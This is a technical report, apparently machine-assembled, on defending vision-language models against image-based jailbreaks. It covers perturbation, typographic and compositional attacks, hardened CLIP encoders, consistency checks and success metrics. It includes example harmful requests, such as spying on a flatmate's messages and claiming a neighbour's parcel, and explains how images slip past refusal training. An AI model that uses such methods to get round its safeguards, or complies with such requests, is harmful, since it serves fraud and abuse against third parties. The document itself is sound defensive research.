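# Adversarial training and cross-modality consistency checks as defences against multimodal jailbreaks, and their reported limits

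## How images are used to jailbreak AI models, and what the two defences aim to do

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide such help anyway. Because the model accepts pictures as well as text, an attacker can use either one, or a combination of the two, to jailbreak it.

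Two types of defence aim to stop image-based jailbreaks. Adversarial training changes the model by training it on inputs that developers have altered to make it fail, until it behaves well on them. A cross-modality consistency check usually leaves the model unchanged. It compares the content of the image with that of the text, and blocks or inspects the input if the relation between them looks abnormal. Which attacks either defence might stop depends a good deal on how the language model takes in images.

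### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes in the following notation. An image encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ turns a picture $I$ into a sequence of vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I)$. A projector $\mathcal{P}$ converts these into the format that the language model uses for words, $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$. The language model then reads $Z$ together with the user's text and writes an answer. Vectors like these, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text inside a model, are called embeddings.

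Much of the jailbreak research uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. According to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. A two-layer projector passes 576 vectors per picture to Vicuna-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Vicuna processes these vectors like 576 extra words in the prompt, except that they need not match anything in its vocabulary.

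Newer models keep the same basic design but connect its parts more closely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a projector and a language model. The projector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one vector, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone, then trained all the parts together on about two trillion tokens (words, pieces of words or pieces of images). Joint training of this kind is now the norm, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) notes; the older method froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. Qwen3.5's developers went further and trained it on mixed text, images and video from the outset, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

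At least one current model, Gemma-4-12B, has no separate image encoder. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that the model feeds raw patches of pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. Some defences work by hardening the encoder, so they have nothing to harden in this model.

### Why safety training on text may not carry over

Developers have done most of their safety training in text. A language model that has learned to refuse a typed request may still comply when part of the request is in an image. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) sums up the research, much of it on models from 2023 and 2024, and concludes that safety work in one modality does not automatically extend to another. Researchers mostly agree that this gap exists but agree less about its cause.

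The simplest explanation is that the model learned to process images, but few of the examples that taught it to refuse included them. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They collected harmful and harmless requests, each with a related image, and made a text-only version of each request by replacing the image with a caption. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the probe was right about 90% of the time for the text versions and about 65% of the time for the versions with images, where guessing would give 50%.

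When Zou and colleagues trained the probe on text and applied it to requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. Adding a picture had moved the activations towards the region where harmless text requests lie, and the further they moved, the more often the jailbreak worked. This is good evidence that activations shift in these two models, both small and old, but weaker evidence that the picture alone causes the shift. The captioning model saw the request before it wrote the caption, so it may have spelled out what the picture only implied.

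Images may get past a model's refusals because the language model has lost its safety training, or because the picture fails to trigger it. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of three vision-language models that found a "forgetting effect", in which training on visual instructions weakened the models' tendency to refuse. But Zou and colleagues cite work in which the underlying language model, tested after such training, had lost very little of that tendency. If it does survive, converting the picture into words should restore the refusals, and a whole group of defences depends on this.

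*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) traces the problem back to pretraining, when a gap forms between image and text embeddings that persists through later tuning. In several open models, the two kinds of embedding occupy separate regions, and the models with a wider gap answered harmful prompts less safely. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and it does not show how models trained on images from the beginning, such as Qwen3.5, would fare. Such training might well narrow the gap, but it would not by itself supply examples of harmful images to refuse.

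### Three classes of attack

A **perturbation attack** adds computed noise to an image. Suppose a user asks for a cruel poem about a colleague and the model declines. The user then attaches a holiday photograph to which a program has added a faint pattern. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the encoder produces different numbers, and the model writes the poem. The attack works because an encoder can react sharply to changes too small for people to notice. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace this sensitivity to earlier vision systems, from which developers take the encoders ready-made. A noise pattern may work for only one request or for many.

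A **typographic attack** puts the harmful request into the image as plainly visible words or pictures. For example, a photograph might show a sticky note asking how to read a flatmate's messages without her noticing, while the typed prompt says "please help with the note". The model can read the note because its developers wanted it to read notes, menus and contracts; the Qwen team assembled some 30 million images of text for that purpose. The image can also show a picture of something that the typed prompt calls only "this object". The attack works because the model has learned to refuse a typed question more reliably than the same question in a photograph.

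**Compositional harm** arises when an image and a text that are harmless alone become harmful together. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, with a neighbour's name on the label, and ask the model to "write a note to the courier saying this parcel is mine". The request is harmful only because the label shows that the parcel is the neighbour's, so a filter that checks the image and the text separately would miss it.

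The surveys define these categories differently, which can mislead anyone comparing claims. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, divide threats into those that enter through one modality, those that disturb the alignment between modalities, and "fused" risks, where signals that look benign separately are harmful in combination. They list FigStep, a well-known typographic attack, under both the single-modality and the fused heading. Their other fused examples mostly involve an attacker who has tampered with the training data or the inputs, whereas the parcel example needs no tampering. *One Modality to Forget Them All* uses "compositional" for attacks that pair a noisy image with innocent text, which this report calls perturbation attacks. A defence that does well on "compositional attacks" in that sense may never have been tested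 on anything like the parcel example.

Attackers also mix the classes. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes HADES, an attack that combines lettering, a generated harmful picture and computed noise in a single image.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a harmful answer more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. They can probe by trial and error, build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, or use something that needs no computation, such as a readable note.

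An intermediate case between the two matters more for vision-language models than for most software, because many of these models reuse a public encoder. An attacker with access only to the encoder can adjust an image until its embedding resembles that of harmful material, so keeping the language model secret gives less protection than one might expect.

Jain and colleagues classify 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses by the attacker's access to the model: 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 partial access, and 9 a mix of levels. White-box results serve as a worst case, while black-box results indicate what outsiders can do to a commercial service. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, whether access to the model is white-box or black-box. Li and colleagues criticise many defences for being tested only against fixed attacks, which were devised before the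 defence existed. Good results in such tests are weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

### Adversarial training: preparing for the worst input in a set

To train against the worst input, one first has to say which inputs count. For noise, researchers set a limit on how far any pixel may move. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets every one of these numbers go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In notation, if $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ the bound, the condition is

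$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255,$$

where the symbol on the left stands for the largest change to any single value. Other ways of measuring $\delta$ are possible. One counts how many pixels change and lets each of them change a lot, which suits a sticker better than a haze.

The limit keeps changes visually small, but it still permits far too many images to check one by one. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, which makes 338,688 numbers, and most of them may take 17 different values. The number of permitted images around a single photograph therefore has more than 400,000 digits.

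Adversarial training handles this with an optimisation inside another optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is a training input, and $y$ is the desired behaviour for that input. The loss $L$ increases as the model's output departs from $y$. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the average loss when an attacker can first change each input in whichever permitted way raises the loss most.

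The inner step, in brackets, holds the model fixed and searches the allowed set for the worst $\delta$, as an attacker would. The outer step holds that $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered input. The inner step then repeats, because the improved model has new weak points. Jain and colleagues trace the method to work on image classifiers by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, where $y$ was the correct label. For a vision-language model, $y$ might be a refusal or the model's output for the clean image.

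This procedure seeks a guarantee only within the allowed set. A typographic attack falls well outside it, because turning a white pixel black changes its values by 255 steps, roughly thirty times the bound. A model that resists all noise within the bound may therefore still follow the text on the sticky note. The parcel photograph is unaltered, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound has no effect. Training would help in that case only if the examples included such pairs of image and text, with refusal as the target response.

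Even inside the set, adversarial training gives less protection than the formula implies, because trainers cannot solve the inner step exactly. They use a bad $\delta$ found in a limited number of gradient steps, and a stronger search may later find a worse one. Proofs exist for some components. For example, randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, can certify that a prediction stays the same within a given distance. But Jain and colleagues report that certifying the whole chain, from the encoder to the written answer, remains difficult.

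Systems differ in the set of permitted changes, which may apply to the text, to the vectors that the language model receives, or to image and text at once. A larger set should give more protection, but it is harder for the model to handle while staying useful on ordinary pictures. The model usually loses some accuracy. When the training target is a refusal, the model may also over-refuse, turning away harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

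### Three different things called a consistency check

The phrase "cross-modality consistency" covers at least three tests, and they fail in different places.

One asks **whether image and text match**. A program computes an embedding of each, $u$ for the image and $v$ for the text, and measures their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

a score from -1 to 1 for how closely the two point the same way. The check flags inputs whose score falls outside the ordinary range. There is some reason to look here: Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a class of jailbreaks that exploit conflict between a picture and the words beside it. An unusually high score can be suspicious as well, if someone has tuned the image to resemble a harmful text. Plenty of innocent users, on the other hand,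 attach pictures that have little to do with their question.

Another test asks **whether the match stays stable when the image is cleaned**. The program measures the similarity before and after running the image through a denoiser, and applies a threshold to the change rather than to the score itself. Computed noise depends on exact pixel values, so cleaning should disturb it and make the score jump. An ordinary photograph keeps much the same meaning, so its score should change little. The distinction between the change and the score is easily lost in descriptions of CIDER, one of the best-known checks. Liu and colleagues describe a threshold on the difference that denoising makes, while Li and colleagues describe a search for images that lie abnormally close to the text.

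A related test changes the input in several ways and compares the model's answers instead of the embeddings. Chen and colleagues recommend the general idea, which they call "variant-consistency". Both tests work best against fragile attacks. Letters big enough for a model to read will usually survive a denoiser, so an image of a sticky note can have the same score before and after denoising.

The last test checks **whether a written description of the image changes the safety verdict**. A model describes the image, and a judge, which may be the same model, assesses the request with that description in place of the image. If the typed text looked harmless alone but looks harmful with the description added, the harm came from the image. ECSO, which Liu and colleagues class as a defence that rewrites the output, uses the same conversion so that the language model's text training can take effect.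 The method works to the extent that the model's tendency to refuse survived the visual training.

Of the three tests, this one applies most widely. The description of a sticky note will normally contain its words, and the description of a parcel may contain the neighbour's name. But Zou and colleagues object that captions drop fine detail. If the caption says only "a parcel on a doorstep", the judge has nothing to flag. Noise aimed at the encoder could also corrupt the description, if the same encoder produces it.

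The matching test and the cleaning test measure surface-level consistency, meaning whether the image and text look natural and fit each other by the measure in use, regardless of what is being requested. The parcel and the note to the courier fit each other perfectly, so agreement between image and text does not show that a request is safe.

### How researchers count success

The main figure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer:

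$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

To calculate an attack's success rate, researchers must decide which answers are harmful. Liu and colleagues list the options: human readers, trained toxicity classifiers, a strong language model as judge, or a search for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry". Papers that use different methods can report different success rates for the same answers. The phrase search is simple but crude, since it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and a page of gibberish as a successful attack.

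The natural measure of a check that flags inputs is its detection rate, the share of attack inputs it flags. The attack success rate also depends on how many of the remaining inputs the model refuses. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 attack inputs and the model refuses 60 of the 100 that get through, so 40 succeed. The detection rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 4%. A model with no detector would also have a 4% attack success rate if it refused 960 of the 1,000 inputs.

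A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Liu and colleagues note that detectors often flag benign inputs. When attacks are rare, these false alarms become a larger problem than missed attacks. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real. A service that blocked every flagged request would turn away more than 50 benign requests for each attack it stopped.

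## Robust CLIP: adversarial training of the image encoder

Computed noise has to pass through the image encoder before it can affect the language model, so the encoder is a natural place to apply adversarial training. This also saves work, because many vision-language models contain the same public encoder, CLIP, and a developer who hardens it once can, in principle, use the result in all of them.

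Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust CLIP* how much a model's vulnerability depends on the shared CLIP encoder. They added noise to images, computed to mislead OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model built on CLIP. They then gave the same images to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP with a different language model. LLaVA normally scores about 115 on a standard captioning test, but it scored 25.5 on these images. With a hardened encoder in place of the ordinary one, it scored 108.8.

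### CLIP's shared space for images and text

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Both produce vectors of the same dimension, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and reports that it was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet.

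*Generative Models* (2026) describes the procedure. A program takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image to every text, which fills an $N \times N$ grid. Training raises the scores of the $N$ true pairs relative to all the others. Each image is in effect a multiple-choice question with the $N$ texts as possible answers, and each text is a question with the $N$ images as answers. For an image $x_i$ with text $t_i$, the loss on the image's question is

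$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The full loss averages this with the same expression for the texts.

After this training, a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore sort pictures into categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A program embeds one phrase per category and picks the phrase most similar to the image. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 gets 74.9% right on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but gets none right under attack with noise of at most 2/255.

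CLIP also learned to read lettering in images from the same training, which matters for typographic attacks.

LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. Its developers froze that encoder and trained the projector and the language model to work with its output. If the encoder's representations of ordinary pictures later change, the rest of the model gets inputs it has not learned to interpret.

### TeCoA: hardening the encoder with labels

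Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published the first well-known method, TeCoA, in 2022. The name is short for "text-guided contrastive adversarial training". As *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and text. TeCoA therefore keeps the text in the training. Given an ImageNet photograph $x$ with the correct category $y$, and a phrase $t_k$ for each of the $K$ categories, it minimises

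$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

The inner step uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for an altered image $z$ that the encoder places far from the correct phrase and close to wrong ones. PGD repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. The outer step adjusts the image encoder so that it places $z$ closer to the correct phrase. The text encoder stays fixed.

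*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) gives TeCoA's original settings as two PGD steps, ten passes through the data and a bound of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps and two passes. On a smaller version of CLIP, this change raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%, so the TeCoA in their comparisons is stronger than the original.

Robust CLIP identifies two faults in TeCoA. First, the loss anchors images only to the 1,000 ImageNet phrases, so embeddings of anything else can drift. After TeCoA training at 4/255, the encoder's accuracy at telling car models apart fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, and its average accuracy over 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 54.2%. Second, the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. Training could therefore double every number in an embedding without changing the loss, but LLaVA's projector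 uses the numbers as they are.

### FARE: keeping the embeddings where they were

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed an alternative called FARE, for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". It uses neither labels nor the text encoder. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and train a second copy, $\phi$, with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

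Training uses the frozen encoder's embedding of each clean image $x$ as the target. It runs ten steps of PGD to search for a noisy version $z$ whose embedding under the new encoder is as far as possible from that target, then updates the new encoder to reduce the distance.

The loss mentions only noisy images, but it constrains clean ones too. The unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of $z$, so the maximum can't be smaller than its value there:

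$$\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 \le L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x).$$

If training brought the loss to zero, the new encoder would give every clean training image and its noisy versions the clean image's old embedding. The projector and the language model would still receive the inputs they were trained on. This is why a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else.

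Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that CLIP's link to text survives. For any text $t$, the cosine similarity with the image changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

The bound covers every possible phrase, whereas TeCoA looks after the ImageNet categories only.

In practice the loss does not reach zero, but FARE gets much closer than TeCoA. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the average squared distance between the new and old embeddings of a clean image was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under the worst noise the researchers could find at that bound, the distance from the original clean embedding was 81.9 for FARE, 335.0 for TeCoA and 903.8 for ordinary CLIP.

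The inequality applies only to the vector that summarises the whole image, which the researchers used to compute the loss. LLaVA instead reads a separate vector for each patch of the image, taken from an earlier layer. Early trials that included the patch vectors in the loss needed more memory and brought no improvement, so the case for swapping the encoder rests on experimental results. Those results may not carry over to a model such as Qwen3-VL, which feeds features from three depths of its encoder into the language model.

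Adversarial training took two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. The researchers then tested whether an attacker could force LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". With the ordinary encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at each of two perturbation limits, 2/255 and 4/255. No attempt succeeded at either limit with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

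### The jailbreak test

The same study includes a small jailbreak test. The researchers used a perturbation attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues to compute a noisy image against LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder, so the attack was white-box for the hardened encoders too. They then paired each image with 40 harmful prompts and counted the harmful answers.

| Noise bound | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
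|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With the ordinary encoder, noise added 12 harmful answers at a bound of 16/255, 16 at 32/255 and 24 at 64/255. With FARE, it added 2, 3 and 10. FARE removed about four-fifths of the noise's effect at the two smaller bounds and somewhat more than half at the largest. This is better than one might expect, since the researchers had trained both hardened encoders at only 4/255.

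But LLaVA with the FARE encoder gave 13 harmful answers even without adversarial noise. It gave 12 with the ordinary encoder, and a difference of one prompt is not meaningful in a sample of 40. LLaVA-1.5 gives these answers without being attacked, and a more robust encoder does not prevent them. They account for most of the 15 harmful answers that remain at 16/255.

The results also varied widely by kind of request. At 64/255, the model gave harmful answers to 9 of the 13 prompts about crime with the ordinary encoder, but only 2 with FARE. On the 11 prompts that sought abuse of people for their identity, harmful answers with FARE rose from 3 without noise to 9 at 64/255, close to the ordinary encoder's 11. TeCoA did about as well as FARE overall, so the case for choosing FARE depends on how well the model works when it isn't under attack.

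Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because jailbreak attacks are still improving. Their forced-sentence test shows how easily a weak attack can make an undefended model look partly robust. The attack's success rate against the ordinary encoder at 2/255 was 100% when they ran it for 10,000 steps, but only 59.3% when they stopped after 500.

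*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with the noise bound raised to 128/255 and 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. An automatic classifier flagged 503 outputs with ordinary CLIP and 299 with FARE. So FARE still helps at 32 times its training bound, though both totals include text that the model would have written without the noise.

### What robustness costs

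The hardened encoders make LLaVA worse at ordinary tasks. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this with several standard tests, on all of which a higher score is better. COCO compares the model's captions with captions written by people. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in the picture, so both invented and missed objects lower the score. TextVQA covers questions about text in photographs.

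| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | POPE | TextVQA | COCO under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 84.5 | 37.1 | 3.1 |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 80.8 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 76.3 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| TeCoA trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 35.3 |

Training FARE at a larger bound made it more resistant to attack but worsened its captions. The jailbreak results above are for the 4/255 version, which lowered the COCO score from 115.5 to 102.4 and the POPE score from 84.5 to 76.3. FARE beats TeCoA in every column here, but the ranking depends on the task. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares the two on image classification, with a smaller CLIP and noise of 1/255. On a collection of pet photographs, TeCoA was more robust than FARE but lost much more accuracy on clean images. Ordinary CLIP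 scored 87.4% on clean images and 1.0% under attack, FARE 79.4% and 31.1%, and TeCoA 62.1% and 38.4%.

Fu and Zhang also list methods that do not change CLIP's parameters and appear to avoid the trade-off. One of them, COLA, projects a noisy image's embedding towards the embeddings of the category phrases, and scored 87.9% and 77.2% on the same photographs. I would not rely on such figures for jailbreaks, because the comparison used a ten-step attack at the smallest bound discussed here.

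Some drawbacks of adversarial training appear only outside the usual tests. Malik and colleagues added fog to COCO images at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the most severe, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP and by 84% with FARE, so resistance to adversarial noise evidently does not imply resistance to fog.

They also gave LLaVA two encoders, one ordinary and one robust, to combine clean performance with robustness. Caption quality on clean images recovered, but attacks still succeeded through the weaker encoder. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the COCO score was 18.07, compared with 93.21 for the robust encoder alone.

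### Why a harmful meaning still gets through

FARE trains the new encoder to match its embedding of each adversarially perturbed image to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

The photographs of the sticky note and the parcel contain no computed noise, so each is itself a clean image. Even if FARE worked perfectly on every vector that LLaVA reads, its encoder would produce the same vectors for these photographs as the ordinary encoder, and LLaVA would be just as likely to comply.

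The training also doesn't teach the encoder to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. The training images are ImageNet photographs of objects, and neither loss uses examples of refusals. An encoder could block a harmful picture only by failing to represent it, which would also make descriptions of harmless pictures worse, so refusing is left to the language model.

Tests with harmful text in images fit this account. Malik and colleagues used the black-box version of HADES, which keeps the text and the generated picture but adds no computed noise. Across 600 harmful instructions, the attack succeeded 62.41% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 55.94% with FARE.

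The small improvement may come partly from poorer reading of text in images, since FARE also lowers the TextVQA score. A model can't fulfil a request it can't read, but any safety gained this way would disappear as encoders got better.

### Double Visual Defense: adversarial training from the start

FARE and TeCoA both fine-tune a pretrained encoder on far fewer images than CLIP was trained on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Double Visual Defense* that such brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. They instead trained an encoder on adversarially perturbed images from the start, then trained the whole vision-language model on such images too.

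The first stage trains an encoder called ΔCLIP on CLIP's own task of matching images to texts, but an inner step first adds noise to the images so that they seem to match the wrong texts. The text encoder, already trained on clean data, stays frozen. The data came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs, with original and machine-written captions mixed equally. To save computation, the researchers began with small images and weak attacks. They used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The noise bound rose from 4/255 at first to 8/255 in the last phase. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, whereas FARE needs two passes over ImageNet.

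The second stage, adversarial visual instruction tuning, trains the joined model to answer questions about pictures. The inner step searches for noise that makes the language model predict the wrong next word, and the outer step trains the model to predict the right one despite the noise. The resulting model is Δ²LLaVA.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, attack at 8/255 | Forced sentence at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
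| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 100% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 65.0% |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 76.4 | 55.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 3.3% |

ΔCLIP alone nearly closes the gap in clean captions and more than doubles FARE's score under attack. Its POPE score of 84.8 is close to the 85.9 of an ordinary LLaVA. But the second stage provides most of the protection against attacks at 16/255 that force the model to output a given sentence. That test had only 60 attempts per model, so 3.3% means two successes. The second stage also brings back some of the trade-off between robustness and caption quality, since the most robust model's captions are only about as good as FARE's.

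ΔCLIP also had the advantages over FARE of a larger network, larger input images and far more training data. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They used a similar adversarially pre-trained encoder of the same size as CLIP's and retrained FARE on larger images. Under a strong attack at 8/255, the average caption score over two datasets was 1.09 for ordinary CLIP, 13.03 for FARE and 41.57 for the adversarially pre-trained encoder. On clean images, the three scored 100.3, 87.6 and 96.1 respectively.

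They attribute FARE's limited robustness to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP's embeddings, which is also what lets developers swap it in for CLIP. Their results suggest that training data matters at least as much, since a smaller encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, without that requirement, scored only 7.26. The better encoders are less convenient than FARE because the projector and the language model have to be trained to work with them.

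Both groups also tried skipping the compute-intensive first stage and training a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP on noisy images. Wang and colleagues report that the model collapsed. In the 2026 experiments, the model's average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under the strong attack. The language model apparently cannot learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker can change almost at will.

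### Jailbreaks and lettering with the stronger encoders

Wang and colleagues did not test harmful prompts or typographic jailbreaks. The nearest evidence comes from related encoders in the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues. In their summary of white-box jailbreak tests, they report that their robust models, which were not trained on jailbreaks, produced substantially less toxic text at every noise strength.

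*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested two large encoders already trained adversarially on web data and then on ImageNet. At 128/255, the model produced 137 toxic outputs with one encoder and 272 with the other, compared with 299 with FARE. HADES attacks, which use lettering and generated pictures, succeeded 48.06% and 45.41% of the time, compared with 55.94% with FARE. The stronger encoders therefore help against these attacks, but nearly half still succeed.

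Poor reading is unlikely to be the whole reason. Both encoders score about 25 on TextVQA, far below ordinary CLIP. Sim-CLIP, another hardened encoder, scores about the same, yet HADES succeeded against it 55.78% of the time. The two large encoders also came with newly trained projectors and language models, which may have changed how readily the models refuse. ΔCLIP reads almost as well as ordinary CLIP, scoring 45.1 on TextVQA against 46.1, so a LLaVA built on it should have little trouble reading a sticky note.

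Wang and colleagues also noticed that when they computed strong noise (16/255) against Δ²LLaVA, the altered pictures began to show fragments of the sentence they were trying to make the model produce. Meaningless patterns no longer worked well, so the search produced pictures containing some of the words instead. At this strength, a perturbation attack on a robust model starts to become a typographic one. The researchers suggest that training on typographic attacks might help, but leave this for future work.

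### Hardened encoders on naturally difficult images

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models on images that are difficult for reasons other than adversarial noise. Six were hardened CLIP encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. ΔCLIP was not among them.

One of the collections, RTA-100, consists of 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading label physically attached. The hardened encoders correctly identified 31.6% of these objects and 34.17% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older classifier gets them wrong. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both. Heat maps of the image regions that drive the models' decisions showed that ordinary CLIP relies mainly on the lettering. The hardened encoders used the image more evenly but were still sensitive to the text.

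Wang and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A, from 70.8% for ordinary CLIP to 23.7% for FARE trained at 4/255. ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, about the same as an ordinary encoder trained on public data, which suggests that the loss comes more from the brief fine-tuning on ImageNet than from adversarial training itself.

Jia and colleagues tested classification, segmentation and question answering, but no harmful requests. A misleading label works by making the model rely on the text instead of the object, whereas a typographic jailbreak requires the model to read a request correctly and carry it out. An encoder that learned to ignore false labels could therefore still pass on a harmful written request word for word.

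## SafeMLLM: adversarial training on the language model's inputs

Even with a hardened encoder, the language model still has to refuse harmful requests. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the encoder unchanged and applies adversarial training to the rest of the model. Its method, SafeMLLM, searches for noise that makes the model agree to a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse the request with the noise still in place.

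SafeMLLM combines two older approaches. The first used VLGuard, a set of training examples, to train vision-language models to refuse harmful pictures and questions, but the training included no attacks. The second, used in R2D2 and CAT, trained text-only models against attacks.

### VLGuard: examples of what to refuse

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured the loss of refusals that can follow visual training. They gave the same typed questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. In one test, Vicuna complied with 9.5% of the unsafe questions and LLaVA with 26.5%. Some of LLaVA's training examples were harmful, but removing those a classifier found and retraining the model only lowered LLaVA's rate to 22.5%.

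VLGuard is a dataset built to repair this. Its training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones. For each harmful image, a version of GPT-4 wrote a question and an answer explaining what is wrong with the image. For each harmless image, it wrote one question that the model being trained should answer and one that it should refuse. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting 3,000 or so examples and 5,000 ordinary ones took less than an hour on two GPUs, and the success rate of FigStep, the typographic attack, fell from 90.4% to zero.

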